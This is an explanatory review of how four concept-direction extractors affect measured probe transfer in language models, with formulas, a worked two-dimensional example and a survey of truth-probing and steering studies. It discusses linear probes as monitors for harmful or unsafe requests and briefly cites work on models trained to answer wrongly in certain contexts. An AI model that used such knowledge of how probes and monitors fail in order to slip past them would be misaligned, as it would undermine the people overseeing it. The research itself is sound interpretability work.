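# How the choice of direction extractor changes measured concept transfer in language models

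## What the four extractors compute and what a transfer test measures

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an activation has 4,096 numbers, so it corresponds to a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Most work on concepts uses activations from the residual stream, which is the running sum of the token's input embedding and the outputs of all layers so far.

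Many concepts that people recognise leave a fairly plain trace in this space. For example, activations for true and false sentences often form separate clusters, with a single direction running from one towards the other. A vector w meant to represent a concept in this way is called a concept direction. In probing, researchers score a new activation h by the dot product w·h and take a high score as evidence that the concept is present, which helps them detect things such as false statements or harmful requests. In steering, they add the vector to the activations while the model writes, to change its output.

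Both practices rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a high-level concept corresponds to roughly the same direction in every context. Researchers usually check this for a given concept with a transfer test, in which they compute the direction on one dataset and score it, unchanged, on another. If a direction computed from statements about cities represents truth, it should also separate true from false statements about animals.

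Researchers have to compute a model's concept directions from example activations. Four common procedures for doing this, called extractors, are difference of means, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the logistic probe and principal component analysis (PCA). They often return different vectors from the same activations, and those vectors can perform very differently in the same transfer test. A poor result could mean that the model has no shared direction for the concept, or that it has one and the extractor missed it.

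Before applying any extractor, a researcher also chooses which internal vector to record, at which layer, and for which tokens, as von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) note in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*. They recorded the first tokens of an assistant's reply, and point out that compliance with a request shows most strongly there, in openings such as "Sorry, I cannot". Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, record only the last token of a text. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages over the last eight. Two published results for "difference of means" can therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to the extractor, so the most useful comparisons hold layer and token fixed.

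### The four formulas

Suppose there are n example activations, each a vector of d numbers with a label y that is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The mean activations of the two classes are μ₁ and μ₀, and their difference is Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀. The within-class covariance Σ is a d-by-d matrix that records how activations vary and co-vary among examples with the same label. It is the average of the two classes' covariances, weighted by class size.

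Difference of means is the simplest extractor:

w = Δμ

Other names for the difference of means are mass-mean, DiffMean, DiM and CAA (after contrastive activation addition, a steering method). It needs no training and has no settings to tune. Among unit vectors, the one along Δμ gives the largest gap between the average scores of the two classes. It does not depend on Σ, so it may lie along a direction where examples of the same class vary so widely that the two sets of scores overlap.

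LDA corrects for that scatter:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks the parts of Δμ that lie along directions of large within-class variance and stretches the parts that lie along directions of small variance. The resulting direction maximises the squared distance between the two mean scores divided by the variance of the scores within a class. LDA can also give weight to a coordinate in which the two classes do not differ, if that coordinate helps to cancel noise in another, and this matters a good deal for transfer. When the within-class variance is equal in every direction, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the correction leaves the direction of Δμ unchanged. In this sense, difference of means is LDA with a spherical covariance, as von Rütte and colleagues note.

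A logistic probe is the weight vector of an ordinary classifier. It models the probability that the concept is present as p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), where b is an offset, and an optimiser searches for the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (c/2)‖w‖²

Here Σᵢ is a sum over examples, not the covariance. The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength c. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the difference of means depends only on the two class centroids, whereas the probe comes from optimising a classification objective over all the training activations.

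Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that w is proportional to the sum of (yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ over all examples. A logistic probe is therefore a weighted difference between positive and negative examples, with the most weight on those the classifier gets wrong or only just gets right. Under a very heavy penalty, the predicted probabilities barely vary across examples, so the weights within each class become nearly equal and the probe's direction approaches the difference of means. How far a logistic direction lies from a mean direction thus depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which many readers will overlook.

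PCA, in its basic form, uses no labels. It pools all activations and returns the unit vector along which they vary most, the first principal component. For pooled data the total covariance splits into two parts:

total covariance = Σ + π(1 − π) ΔμΔμᵀ

where π is the share of examples with the concept. Only the second part has to do with the concept. The first principal component therefore lies close to Δμ when the gap between the classes accounts for most of the variation in the data, and otherwise it may follow topic, sentence length or anything else that varies a lot. (Some versions apply PCA to differences between activations, which changes what counts as variation.) The sign of the vector is arbitrary as well, so somebody has to look at labels to decide which end means "true". von Rütte and colleagues, for example, take the component and then fit the offset b by logistic regression on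 labelled data.

### When LDA and the logistic probe coincide

In textbook conditions two of the four extractors give the same answer. Suppose that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that both classes have the same covariance Σ. Taking the ratio of the two densities, the quadratic terms cancel, and the log-odds of the concept given an activation are

log [P(y = 1 | h) / P(y = 0 | h)] = (Σ⁻¹Δμ)·h + constant

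Logistic regression fits exactly this form, with Σ⁻¹Δμ as its weight vector, so the logistic probe and LDA converge on the same direction given unlimited data. Sadeghi and Becker explain that no score of any kind separates two such classes with a higher AUROC (the probability that a random example with the concept scores above a random one without it) than projection onto this direction.

A typical concept dataset has hundreds of examples, while an activation has thousands of dimensions. Both methods behave differently when there are fewer examples (n) than dimensions (d).

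For LDA, the estimated covariance matrix becomes singular, so it has no inverse. The usual fix is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix and compute (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ. When λ is very large, this gives the difference of means direction again. Sadeghi and Becker show that when Σ is singular and λ shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the part of Δμ orthogonal to every direction in which the training examples vary within a class, rather than the textbook LDA direction. Those directions of variation depend partly on which examples were sampled. The effect of a given λ also depends on the model. The average within-class variance per dimension is about 0.01 in the Llama model they study and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model, so a λ much larger than the variance in the Llama model can be negligible in the Gemma model.

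When a logistic probe has fewer training examples than dimensions, some flat boundary will separate the two classes perfectly, almost regardless of how the examples are labeled. Without a penalty, the loss then has no minimum, because lengthening a separating w always lowers it. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the direction of w approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. The few examples at the edge of that gap determine this direction, so moving any other example slightly doesn't change it. A linear support vector machine also aims to maximize the margin, but with a different loss. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) fits both kinds of classifier alongside the difference of means.

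A direction that depends on a few examples should be less repeatable than one that averages over all of them. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) supports this. It splits the topics of a dataset into halves, computes a direction from each half and measures how well the two agree. For English text, in a model labelled E2B and read at the last token, the agreement was 0.858 for difference of means and 0.516 for logistic weights. For Hausa it was 0.708 and 0.298. For Yoruba neither extractor gave a repeatable direction (0.105 and −0.016). The comparison used one fixed penalty and did not choose layers to suit the logistic probe, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A repeatable direction can also be wrong, because if every half of a dataset contains the same confound, the difference of means will reproduce it.

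Different extractors can produce nearly perpendicular directions in a real model. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from the developer (in the system prompt) and the user, then tried to predict which the model would follow from the activation at the last token of the prompt. At its best layer, difference of means reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81, the logistic probe 0.92, and LDA, which they call IID mass-mean, 0.97. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine between directions (1 for the same line, 0 for a right angle) was 0.02 for difference of means and LDA, 0.07 for difference of means and the logistic probe, and 0.30 for LDA and the logistic probe.

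Those accuracies also show that the choice of extractor can change a study's conclusion. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts reached an accuracy of 0.80. Someone who had tried only the difference of means would have reported that the model's activations add almost nothing to this, but with LDA they add 17 points.

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compares the gender subspaces that logistic regression and LEACE, a method built for erasing concepts, find in BERT, an older text model. A classifier could recover gender from either subspace as well as from the full activation. But much of the information about gender remained after the logistic subspace was removed, while almost none remained after the LEACE subspace was removed. A model can hold the same information several times over,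 in which case there is no single right direction for an extractor to find, and directions that work equally well on the data at hand may not do so on other data.

### The transfer test, and two ways to score it

A transfer test is nearly always laid out as a grid, with a row for each benchmark used for fitting and a column for each one used for testing. The diagonal cells give in-domain performance, and the others give transfer. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, is typical. It fits each of five supervised methods, including a linear probe and a mass-mean probe, on 256 labelled responses from one benchmark, uses another 256 to choose the settings and layer, and applies the result unchanged to every other benchmark. High in-domain scores often came with low transfer scores. The study also reports each score on responses matched for length, which is sensible because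 longer answers may differ from shorter ones in their activations and in how often they are right.

A transfer test can vary more than the dataset. It may move from textbook prose to patients' own words, from one language to another, or, as in Tsatsos's work, from one model to its successor. In each case the probe must stay exactly the same. If the researcher rescaled the activations before fitting, that rescaling is part of the probe and must also be applied in the new setting, as Tsatsos does.

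There is less agreement on what to report for each cell. Accuracy is the natural measure, but it requires a threshold, a score above which an example counts as having the concept. A threshold that suits the source dataset may be wrong for the target even if the direction is good. Suppose the scores of the two classes have means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of zero then classifies 84% of examples correctly. Now suppose every score is 2 higher on the target dataset, perhaps because the texts are longer or more formal. The classes are as far apart as before, but accuracy at the old threshold falls to 58% because most examples without the concept now score above zero.

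AUROC avoids this because it depends only on the order of the scores. Adding a constant to every score does not change it, so in the example it is 0.92 before and after. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and a value well below 0.5 means that the direction still separates the classes but points the wrong way.

Using a probe as a monitor requires a threshold, and AUROC does not show whether a threshold will carry over to new data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) examines this for probes that judge whether medical answers are correct. With a fixed cutoff, accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.74 on textbook language and from 0.54 to 0.68 on other registers, such as clinical notes or colloquial speech. Thresholds tuned on one register did not transfer to another, even in cases where AUROC did. Accuracy at a source threshold depends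 on both the direction and the offset, and an extractor can score worse because of the offset alone, so AUROC is the better measure for comparing directions.

### Predicting the score on a target dataset

When the scores are roughly Gaussian, a short formula gives the AUROC of any direction on any dataset. Take a direction w from the source. On the target, let Δμ be the gap between the class means and Σ the within-class covariance, both measured on the target. The average scores of the two classes then differ by w·Δμ, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. The ratio

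d′ = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

is the sensitivity index of signal detection theory (read "d-prime"): the distance between the classes in standard deviations. To get from there to AUROC, draw one example from each class and subtract the scores. The difference has mean w·Δμ and variance 2wᵀΣw, because two independent variances add up. The probability that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the two classes have different covariances, the formula still holds with their simple average as Σ.

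The extractor and the source data affect this formula only through w. A transfer can therefore fail either because the concept's gap on the target points away from w, which shrinks the numerator, or because the target examples vary more along w than the source examples did, which increases the denominator.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, turn the first of these into a proposition. Their setting has two binary concepts, shape and colour. A researcher computes the direction from circles to squares using red objects only, as a difference of means, and then applies it to blue objects. Let u_blue be the difference of means that one would have found among the blue objects, and let α be the cosine between the red and the blue direction. The authors centre the blue activations on the midpoint of the two blue class means, so that the means sit at plus and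 minus half of u_blue. Projected onto the red direction of length one, they sit at plus and minus α‖u_blue‖/2. If the projected scores are Gaussian with standard deviation σ_blue, the share of blue objects that the red probe gets wrong is approximately

error = Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ_blue)

When α is zero, the error is one half, and when α is negative, the red probe does worse than chance on blue objects. When α is positive, a difference-of-means probe transfers better the more closely the concept's directions in the two contexts align. The expression α‖u_blue‖/σ_blue is d′ for this case, so the error in the proposition is Φ(−d′/2), which depends on the same d′ as the AUROC formula.

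The proposition's claim about alignment holds only for a fixed separation ‖u_blue‖ and a fixed spread σ_blue, and a change of dataset will usually alter those too, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The spread also depends on the probe, since it is measured along the red direction. Centring on the blue midpoint assumes the threshold problem is already solved, because a researcher who knows nothing about the target cannot compute that midpoint. The centring does not affect AUROC.

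There is some evidence for the link in a working language model. According to the same theory, nonlinear functions inside a network weaken the alignment between contexts. An experiment therefore switched off one such function in Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, just before the recorded activations. The directions became better aligned for all 18 concepts tested, each a relation between English and another language or a similar bilingual pairing. For 17 of the 18, a linear probe generalised as well as before or better, by about one percentage point on average. This gain has the predicted sign but is small.

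Tsatsos found that a sizeable rotation can do almost no harm to a transferred probe. He trained logistic probes to tell unsafe from safe requests in four base models, then applied them to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a "distilled" model that other developers had trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The prompts came from XSTest, whose safe requests deliberately contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. The difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35° from base model to successor, while the transferred probe's AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

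If rotation were the only factor, a transferred probe would keep a share of the class separation equal to the cosine of the angle, which is 0.82 to 0.86 for the distilled models. The measured share was higher, at 0.88 to 0.98. One possible reason is that the angle describes the difference-of-means direction, while the probe is logistic, and the two directions may rotate by different amounts. Part of the rotation may also be into directions along which the prompts barely vary.

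Results of this kind are partly due to AUROC itself, which flattens out near its maximum. A d′ of 4 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.998, and reducing d′ by almost a fifth, to 3.3, lowers the AUROC only to 0.99. A table in which all extractors transfer at 0.98 or 0.99 may therefore hide differences that would be plain on a harder target.

### A worked example in two dimensions

The formula is easiest to trust after working through it once with numbers small enough to check by hand. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, the classes are balanced and Gaussian, and the within-class covariance on the source is

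Σ = [[1, 2], [2, 5]]

The first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 5, and the two are positively correlated. The concept shifts the first coordinate by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, so Δμ = (2, 0). The second coordinate could represent something irrelevant to the concept, such as sentence length.

Difference of means returns (2, 0), which we can rescale to (1, 0) because a vector's length does not affect its AUROC. Along this direction, the class means are 2 apart and the variance is 1, so d′ = 2 and the AUROC is 0.92.

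LDA multiplies (2, 0) by the inverse covariance, [[5, −2], [−2, 1]], to get (10, −4), which has the same direction as (5, −2). Up to scale, its score is the first coordinate minus 0.4 times the second. The second coordinate carries no information about the concept, but it shares noise with the first, so subtracting a portion of it reduces the within-class variance from 1 to 0.2. The distance between the classes is still 2, so d′ is now about 4.5 and the AUROC is 0.999. With enough data, a logistic probe would find the same direction, because the classes are Gaussian and share their covariance.

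PCA uses the total covariance. With balanced classes, this is Σ plus a quarter of ΔμΔμᵀ, or [[2, 2], [2, 5]]. The direction of largest variance is (1, 2), which is mostly the sentence-length coordinate. Projected onto (1, 2), the class means are 2 apart and the within-class variance is 29, so d′ is 0.37 and the AUROC is 0.60.

LDA does best on the source dataset, but it can do worse than difference of means after transfer. We can apply all three directions to a target dataset where the concept still shifts the activations by (2, 0) but the correlation between the coordinates has flipped, so that the covariance is [[1, −2], [−2, 5]]. Difference of means uses only the first coordinate, whose variance is unchanged, so its AUROC stays at 0.92. LDA's subtraction, which cancelled noise on the source, now adds it. The variance of its score rises from 0.2 to 3.4, and its AUROC falls to 0.78. The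 mean differences on source and target are identical, so the concept's own direction has not moved, and α in the sense of Yang and colleagues is exactly 1. A difference-of-means probe therefore transfers without loss, as their proposition implies.

Difference of means can also transfer worse than LDA. Suppose the covariance is the original one, but the source dataset has a confound: its positive examples are also longer, and the gap between the class means is (2, 4). Difference of means now returns (1, 2), which points mainly along the confound, while LDA returns (1, 0). Nobody would notice the problem from the source scores, which are 0.91 for difference of means and 0.92 for LDA. On a target without the confound, where Δμ = (2, 0) and the covariance is the same as in the source, difference of means drops to 0.60 and LDA stays at 0.92.

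LDA assigns no weight to the second coordinate because, within each class, a rise of 1 in the first coordinate goes along with an average rise of 2 in the second. A gap of 2 in the first therefore predicts a gap of 4 in the second, which is the gap in the confounded source, so the second coordinate adds nothing once the first is known. Misalignment explains only part of the loss for the difference of means, with a cosine of 0.45 between (2, 4) and (2, 0). The rest comes from the greater spread of the target scores along the confounded direction, where the standard deviation is 2.4 instead of 1.

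LDA worked well in that example only because the confound had exactly the size that the covariance predicts. If the confound is slightly larger, with a source gap of (2, 6), LDA treats the excess as signal and returns (−1, 1), the second coordinate minus the first. This direction scores 0.98 on the source but 0.16 on the clean target, far below chance, because the concept there raises only the first coordinate, which now has a negative weight. Difference of means scores 0.97 on the source and 0.57 on the target, which is poor but above chance.

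| Source and target | Difference of means | LDA | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source gap (2, 0); target has the same gap and the flipped correlation | 0.92 at home, 0.92 on target | 0.999 at home, 0.78 on target | 0.60 at home, 0.65 on target |
| Source gap (2, 4); target gap (2, 0), same covariance | 0.91 at home, 0.60 on target | 0.92 at home, 0.92 on target | 0.90 at home, 0.60 on target |
| Source gap (2, 6); target gap (2, 0), same covariance | 0.97 at home, 0.57 on target | 0.98 at home, 0.16 on target | 0.97 at home, 0.58 on target |

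PCA's score on the dataset it was fit on rises from 0.60 to at least 0.90 when that dataset contains a confound, because the gap between the classes then lies near the direction of largest variance. A high PCA score on one dataset therefore doesn't prove that the extractor found the concept.

Neither difference of means nor LDA transfers better in general. Difference of means can transfer poorly when something other than the concept also distinguishes the two classes on the source. LDA has the same weakness, with less predictable effects, and can also transfer poorly when the way activations co-vary within a class changes between source and target. Source scores are little help in choosing between them, because in both confounded cases the two extractors score within about a point of each other on the source but more than 30 points apart on the target.

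## True and false statements: similar accuracy, different effects on the model

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) computed truth directions in Meta's early Llama models with different extractors and measured how well each direction separated true from false statements on other datasets. They then added the same directions to the model's activations to test whether it would call false statements true. The extractors classified statements about equally well, but the difference of means changed the model's answers much more than the logistic probe did. The models date from 2023, and the later work described below repeats only part of the comparison on newer ones.

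### The statements, and where to read the activations

Earlier truth probes had failed on changes as simple as adding "not", which suggested they had learned something that merely correlates with truth in their training data. Marks and Tegmark therefore built datasets of short, uncontroversial statements from templates. The main one has 1,496 statements about cities, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", with one true and one false statement for each city. They sampled countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each appears in the true ones, so that the country's name alone doesn't indicate whether a statement is true.

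Other datasets contain 354 translations of Spanish words and 1,980 numerical comparisons in each of two forms ("larger than" and "smaller than"). Others negate the city and translation statements, or join two city statements with "and" or "or". Three datasets from other researchers provide harder tests, with more varied and sometimes ambiguous claims. The last dataset contains 10,000 texts without truth values, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token according to LLaMA-13B. It helps distinguish a direction for truth from a direction for plausible text.

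Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to decide which activations to record in LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B. They gave each model a prompt ending in a false statement (the Spanish word "uno" means "floor") and asked whether the statement was true or false. They then replaced the model's activations, one at a time, with those from a run where the statement was true ("uno" means "one"). If replacing an activation shifts the answer towards TRUE, the answer depends on what that activation holds.

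Three groups of activations mattered in LLaMA-13B: one over the changed word, one over the end of the statement, and one over the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that the model computes and stores the truth value in the second group, which spans layers 7 to 13. They took the activations for their probes from the last of these layers, over the full stop. In LLaMA-2-13B the group sits one layer later, so they used layer 14. The 2024 conference version of the study adds LLaMA-2-70B, which shows this pattern for the city statements but not for the translations, so a good choice of token in one model may not suit another.

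### Which training sets transfer

Marks and Tegmark compared three extractors: the difference of means (which they call mass-mean probing), the logistic probe, and contrast-consistent search (CCS), an unsupervised method from Burns and colleagues. CCS takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as a statement about a city and its negation, and looks for a direction along which the two statements in each pair lie far apart. The sign of that direction is arbitrary because CCS doesn't use labels showing which statement is true.

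The difference of means, the logistic probe and CCS all transferred well. When Marks and Tegmark trained them only on numerical comparisons, each correctly classified at least 92% of the statements about Spanish translations, though the two kinds of statement have almost nothing in common except that they can be true or false. Averaged over all combinations of training and test set, the difference of means did slightly better than the other two.

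That small lead is hard to rely on. To demonstrate a software framework for such studies, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) re-ran part of the experiment in *MURANO*. They trained difference-of-means and logistic probes on two training sets, tested them on six datasets, and compared the 24 accuracies with the published ones. The largest discrepancy was 10.53 percentage points. If one accuracy can differ that much between two runs of the same design, a slight average advantage for one extractor is weak evidence that it is better.

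Marks and Tegmark centred every dataset on its own mean, so no threshold had to carry over from one dataset to another. When they tested on held-out statements from the training dataset, their mass-mean probe included the inverse covariance, which makes it LDA. They used the plain difference of means only for the transfer scores. Their finding that mass-mean and logistic probes are about equally accurate on the training dataset therefore applies to LDA, and theory predicts it.

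Probes trained on city statements transferred poorly to the negated statements, and probes trained on "larger than" transferred poorly to "smaller than", because the direction from false to true statements differs between the datasets. In plots of the activations, the directions for city statements and their negations are roughly perpendicular, and those for the two kinds of comparison are nearly opposite.

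Marks and Tegmark consider that the model might have no general truth direction, or a separate one for each type of statement. The explanation they favour is that it has one, mixed with another feature whose link to truth changes between datasets. The other feature could be how closely two words are associated. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, which goes with truth in "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in "Paris is not in France". If truth shifts the activations by t and association shifts them by f, the gap between the class means is t + f for city statements and t − f for their negations. The dot product of the two gaps is

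(t + f)·(t − f) = ‖t‖² − ‖f‖²

which is zero when the two shifts are equally long. When f is much longer than t, the gaps are nearly opposite, as with the comparisons. In LLaMA-13B, the gaps for cities and negated cities are nearly opposite at layer 8 and perpendicular by layer 10, which fits a truth feature that grows as the text passes through the layers.

The same sum shows why it helps to train on statements together with their negations. The two datasets are equally large and balanced, so the association feature f cancels and the difference of means over both is t, the average of t + f and t − f. Marks and Tegmark found better transfer from such combined training sets, including with the logistic probe. However, a logistic probe will still adjust its direction to cancel the feature's variation within each class.

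The models represent something about truth beyond plausibility, at least for statements this simple. Probes trained on the likely and unlikely texts did better than chance on some datasets but generally did poorly, especially on negations and comparisons, where the more plausible statement is often not the true one. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from closely related properties, such as being commonly believed.

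### Adding a direction to change the verdict

The intervention starts from a prompt with several translation statements, each followed by the correct label, TRUE or FALSE. One more statement comes at the end without a label. The model's verdict is the probability difference

PD = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE)

for the next token. Marks and Tegmark first measured PD with no interference. For a false final statement, they then ran the model again and added the truth direction to the activations in the middle group, that is, over the end of the statement at seven successive layers. For a true statement they subtracted it. Since the residual stream is a running sum, these additions accumulate, and by the seventh layer the activation has moved by roughly seven times the vector, apart from any reaction of the layers in between.

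They report the result as a normalised indirect effect (NIE). For false statements it is

NIE = (PD*⁻ − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

where PD⁻ and PD⁺ are the average differences for false and true statements without intervention, and PD*⁻ is the average for false statements with it. Suppose the model averages −0.6 on false statements and +0.5 on true ones, and the intervention raises the false ones to +0.17. The NIE is then 0.77/1.1, or 0.7, because the intervention has covered 70% of the distance. At 0 it has done nothing, and at 1 the model is as sure of the false statements as it normally is of true ones. Values above 1 mean that it is even surer. For true statements the formula is the same with the roles exchanged.

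All the directions in the table come from other datasets, while the interventions use the Spanish translations.

| Extractor and training data | LLaMA-13B, false to true | LLaMA-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe, cities | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Difference of means, cities | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Logistic probe, cities and negations | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
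| Difference of means, cities and negations | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| CCS, cities and negations | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Logistic probe, likely and unlikely text | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means, likely and unlikely text | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

When the concept is truth, the difference of means has a larger effect than the logistic probe in all eight of the table's comparisons. The margin ranges from 0.20 to 1.04, although transfer accuracies differ only slightly. CCS falls between the two each time. In the strongest case, LLaMA-13B goes from answering TRUE with an average probability of 77% to answering FALSE with 92%.

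The eight comparisons are far from independent because they use two models of the same size and family, two overlapping training sets, and one set of 354 test statements, each preceded by the same labelled examples. The sign of the gap is consistent, but its size varies so much that no single figure would be much use in other settings.

In the last two rows, the directions come from likely and unlikely text, which has no truth values. The difference of means from this text still reaches an NIE of about 0.6 and exceeds the logistic probe trained on true and false city statements in all four columns. Perhaps this is because a correct translation is also more plausible text than a wrong one. Marks and Tegmark stress that directions from likely and unlikely text have a much smaller effect than the truth directions, which is correct for logistic probes. But a large NIE doesn't establish that a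 direction represents truth, and here the choice of extractor mattered more than whether the training data had anything to do with truth.

### Does the tilt explain the gap?

Marks and Tegmark attribute the difference between the extractors to a feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction θ_f is not perpendicular to the truth direction θ_t. In their explanation, a logistic probe tilts away from θ_f, as LDA did in the earlier two-dimensional example, so it separates true from false statements well but its direction differs from θ_t. The difference of means recovers θ_t because the other feature is equally common among true and false statements and averages out.

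This is a convincing reason for the two directions to differ. It is less clear that it accounts for the weaker effect on the model, and here the length of the added vectors matters. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, by the score of its own probe, it carries the average false statement to the average true one. For a probe direction w of length one, the vector they add is then

v = (w·Δμ) w

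which is the projection of Δμ onto w. For the difference of means this is Δμ itself. For a logistic probe it is shorter, by a factor equal to the cosine of the angle between the two directions. So the lengths were not matched, and the logistic vector was always the shorter one.

In the paper's two-feature picture, a fully tilted logistic probe points along θ_t − cθ_f, with c chosen to make it perpendicular to θ_f, and the scaling rule returns exactly that vector. The logistic intervention thus adds the same amount of truth as the difference of means does, and also removes some of the other feature. A model whose later layers could read the two features separately would respond equally to both interventions. The tilt would weaken the effect only if something else were also true, for instance that the verdict also depends on the other feature, or that the later layers respond to whatever lies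 along θ_t, including interference.

If only the component along θ_t has an effect, the logistic vector's effect is scaled by the square of the cosine of its angle to θ_t, because the vector is both shorter and points in a different direction. At 45° it would have half the effect of the difference of means, compared with 71% if the vectors had equal length. The scaling could therefore explain a good part of the gap, though under this assumption not all of it. The published table has no row for vectors of equal length, so it can't be used to determine how much.

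A shortage of data may also contribute. An activation in LLaMA-13B has 5,120 numbers, but the training portion of the city dataset has only about 1,200 statements, so the logistic direction will partly reflect chance features of the sample. Those parts of the direction would probably have little effect on whether the model treats a statement as true. Adding the negated statements raised the logistic probe's NIE by 0.27 on average and that of the difference of means by 0.15. This would be expected if the negations cancel a confound, but also if the logistic probe had too little data, since the negations double the training set.

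### The earlier result from Inference-Time Intervention

Marks and Tegmark took the name "mass-mean" from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li et al., 2023), a steering study published a few months before theirs. Li, Patel and colleagues wanted to make LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on the output of every attention head. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' outputs along a truthful direction as the model generated each token of its answer.

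The study tried several directions and searched for the best strength separately for each. The score is the share of answers that a fine-tuned GPT-3 judged true, multiplied by the share it judged informative. Without the second factor, a model could score well by declining to comment.

| Direction | True and informative (%) | Change in predictions on ordinary text (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5 | 0 |
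| Random | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 33.4 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 42.3 | 0.27 |

Shifting along the difference of means improved the score by 11.8 points, while shifting along the probe's weights improved it by 4.3. As Li and colleagues point out, shifting a head's output along the probe's weights amounts to one step of gradient descent towards a higher predicted chance of truth. This changes the probe's prediction fastest, but the rest of the model may respond quite differently.

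Neither of the earlier doubts applies here in the same form. A head's output in LLaMA-7B has only 128 numbers, and there were thousands of labelled answers, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain why the probe's weights did worse. Li and colleagues also compared each direction at its own best strength, so the difference isn't due to weak intervention alone. They note that the difference of means tolerated stronger interventions.

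But the difference of means also disturbed the model more. Its KL divergence, in the last column, was over four times as large, meaning that the intervention changed next-token predictions on ordinary web text more. Li and colleagues did not compare the directions at an equal level of disturbance. They measured the intervention's strength in standard deviations of the activations along the chosen direction. This unit also tends to make the intervention larger for the difference of means, because a trained probe avoids directions along which the activations vary widely.

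### What newer models have confirmed

Later experiments also show that the difference of means is effective for changing whether a model judges a statement true or false. There is less evidence on whether it still works better than a trained logistic probe.

In the closest replication, Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the intervention on LLaMA-2-13B, using the difference of means from city statements and their negations. They obtained an NIE of 0.88 for false statements and 0.98 for true ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the 2024 version of Marks and Tegmark's paper. They did not repeat the logistic regression intervention, so they did not test the gap between extractors that Marks and Tegmark reported.

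*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports steering models from the Mistral, Qwen, SmolLM and Llama families along difference-of-means truth vectors. The models switched their labels in almost all cases, except for Qwen, which did so fully on only some of the data. Mistral and Qwen generally needed stronger steering than the other two. These results extend the effect beyond the first Llama models, but they don't show which extractor is better because they include no logistic probe for comparison.

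Two studies compare directions. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models fine-tuned to make systematic errors in certain contexts, and again found that the difference of means had the most influence on the output. Instead of adding a vector, it reflected each activation about the average along the probe's direction, moving it to the same distance on the other side. This method doesn't require choosing a vector length, but activations still move further along directions in which they vary more, which probably favours the difference of means. The effects were fairly small in the middle layers.

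Sadeghi and Becker recently compared the difference of means with regularised forms of LDA in Llama-3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3. They held the disturbance on neutral text fixed and found that the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. They say that their results do not concern trained logistic probes.

The idea of a single truth direction has held up less well than the steering result. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of sixteen models, argues that common probing methods fail to find reliable, transferable patterns, and that truth and falsehood are not simple opposites along one line. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), Bürger and colleagues showed in 2024 that affirmative and negated statements share a representation of truth that takes up several dimensions. *From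 Directions to Cones* (2025) uses sets of directions to flip true-or-false answers in several model families. If truth occupies several dimensions, the difference of means and the logistic probe may each capture a different part of it, so the gap between their effects need not mean that one extractor found the truth direction and the other missed it.

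## Two wider comparisons of truth probes: the ranking depends on the test

Marks and Tegmark found that three extractors transferred about equally well between sets of short factual statements. Two later studies used harder tests, one with seven extractors and one with eight. In one study, the best extractor for arithmetic was not the best for other subjects. In the other, most extractors scored about the same, and the choice of training dataset seems to have mattered more than the choice of extractor.

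### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

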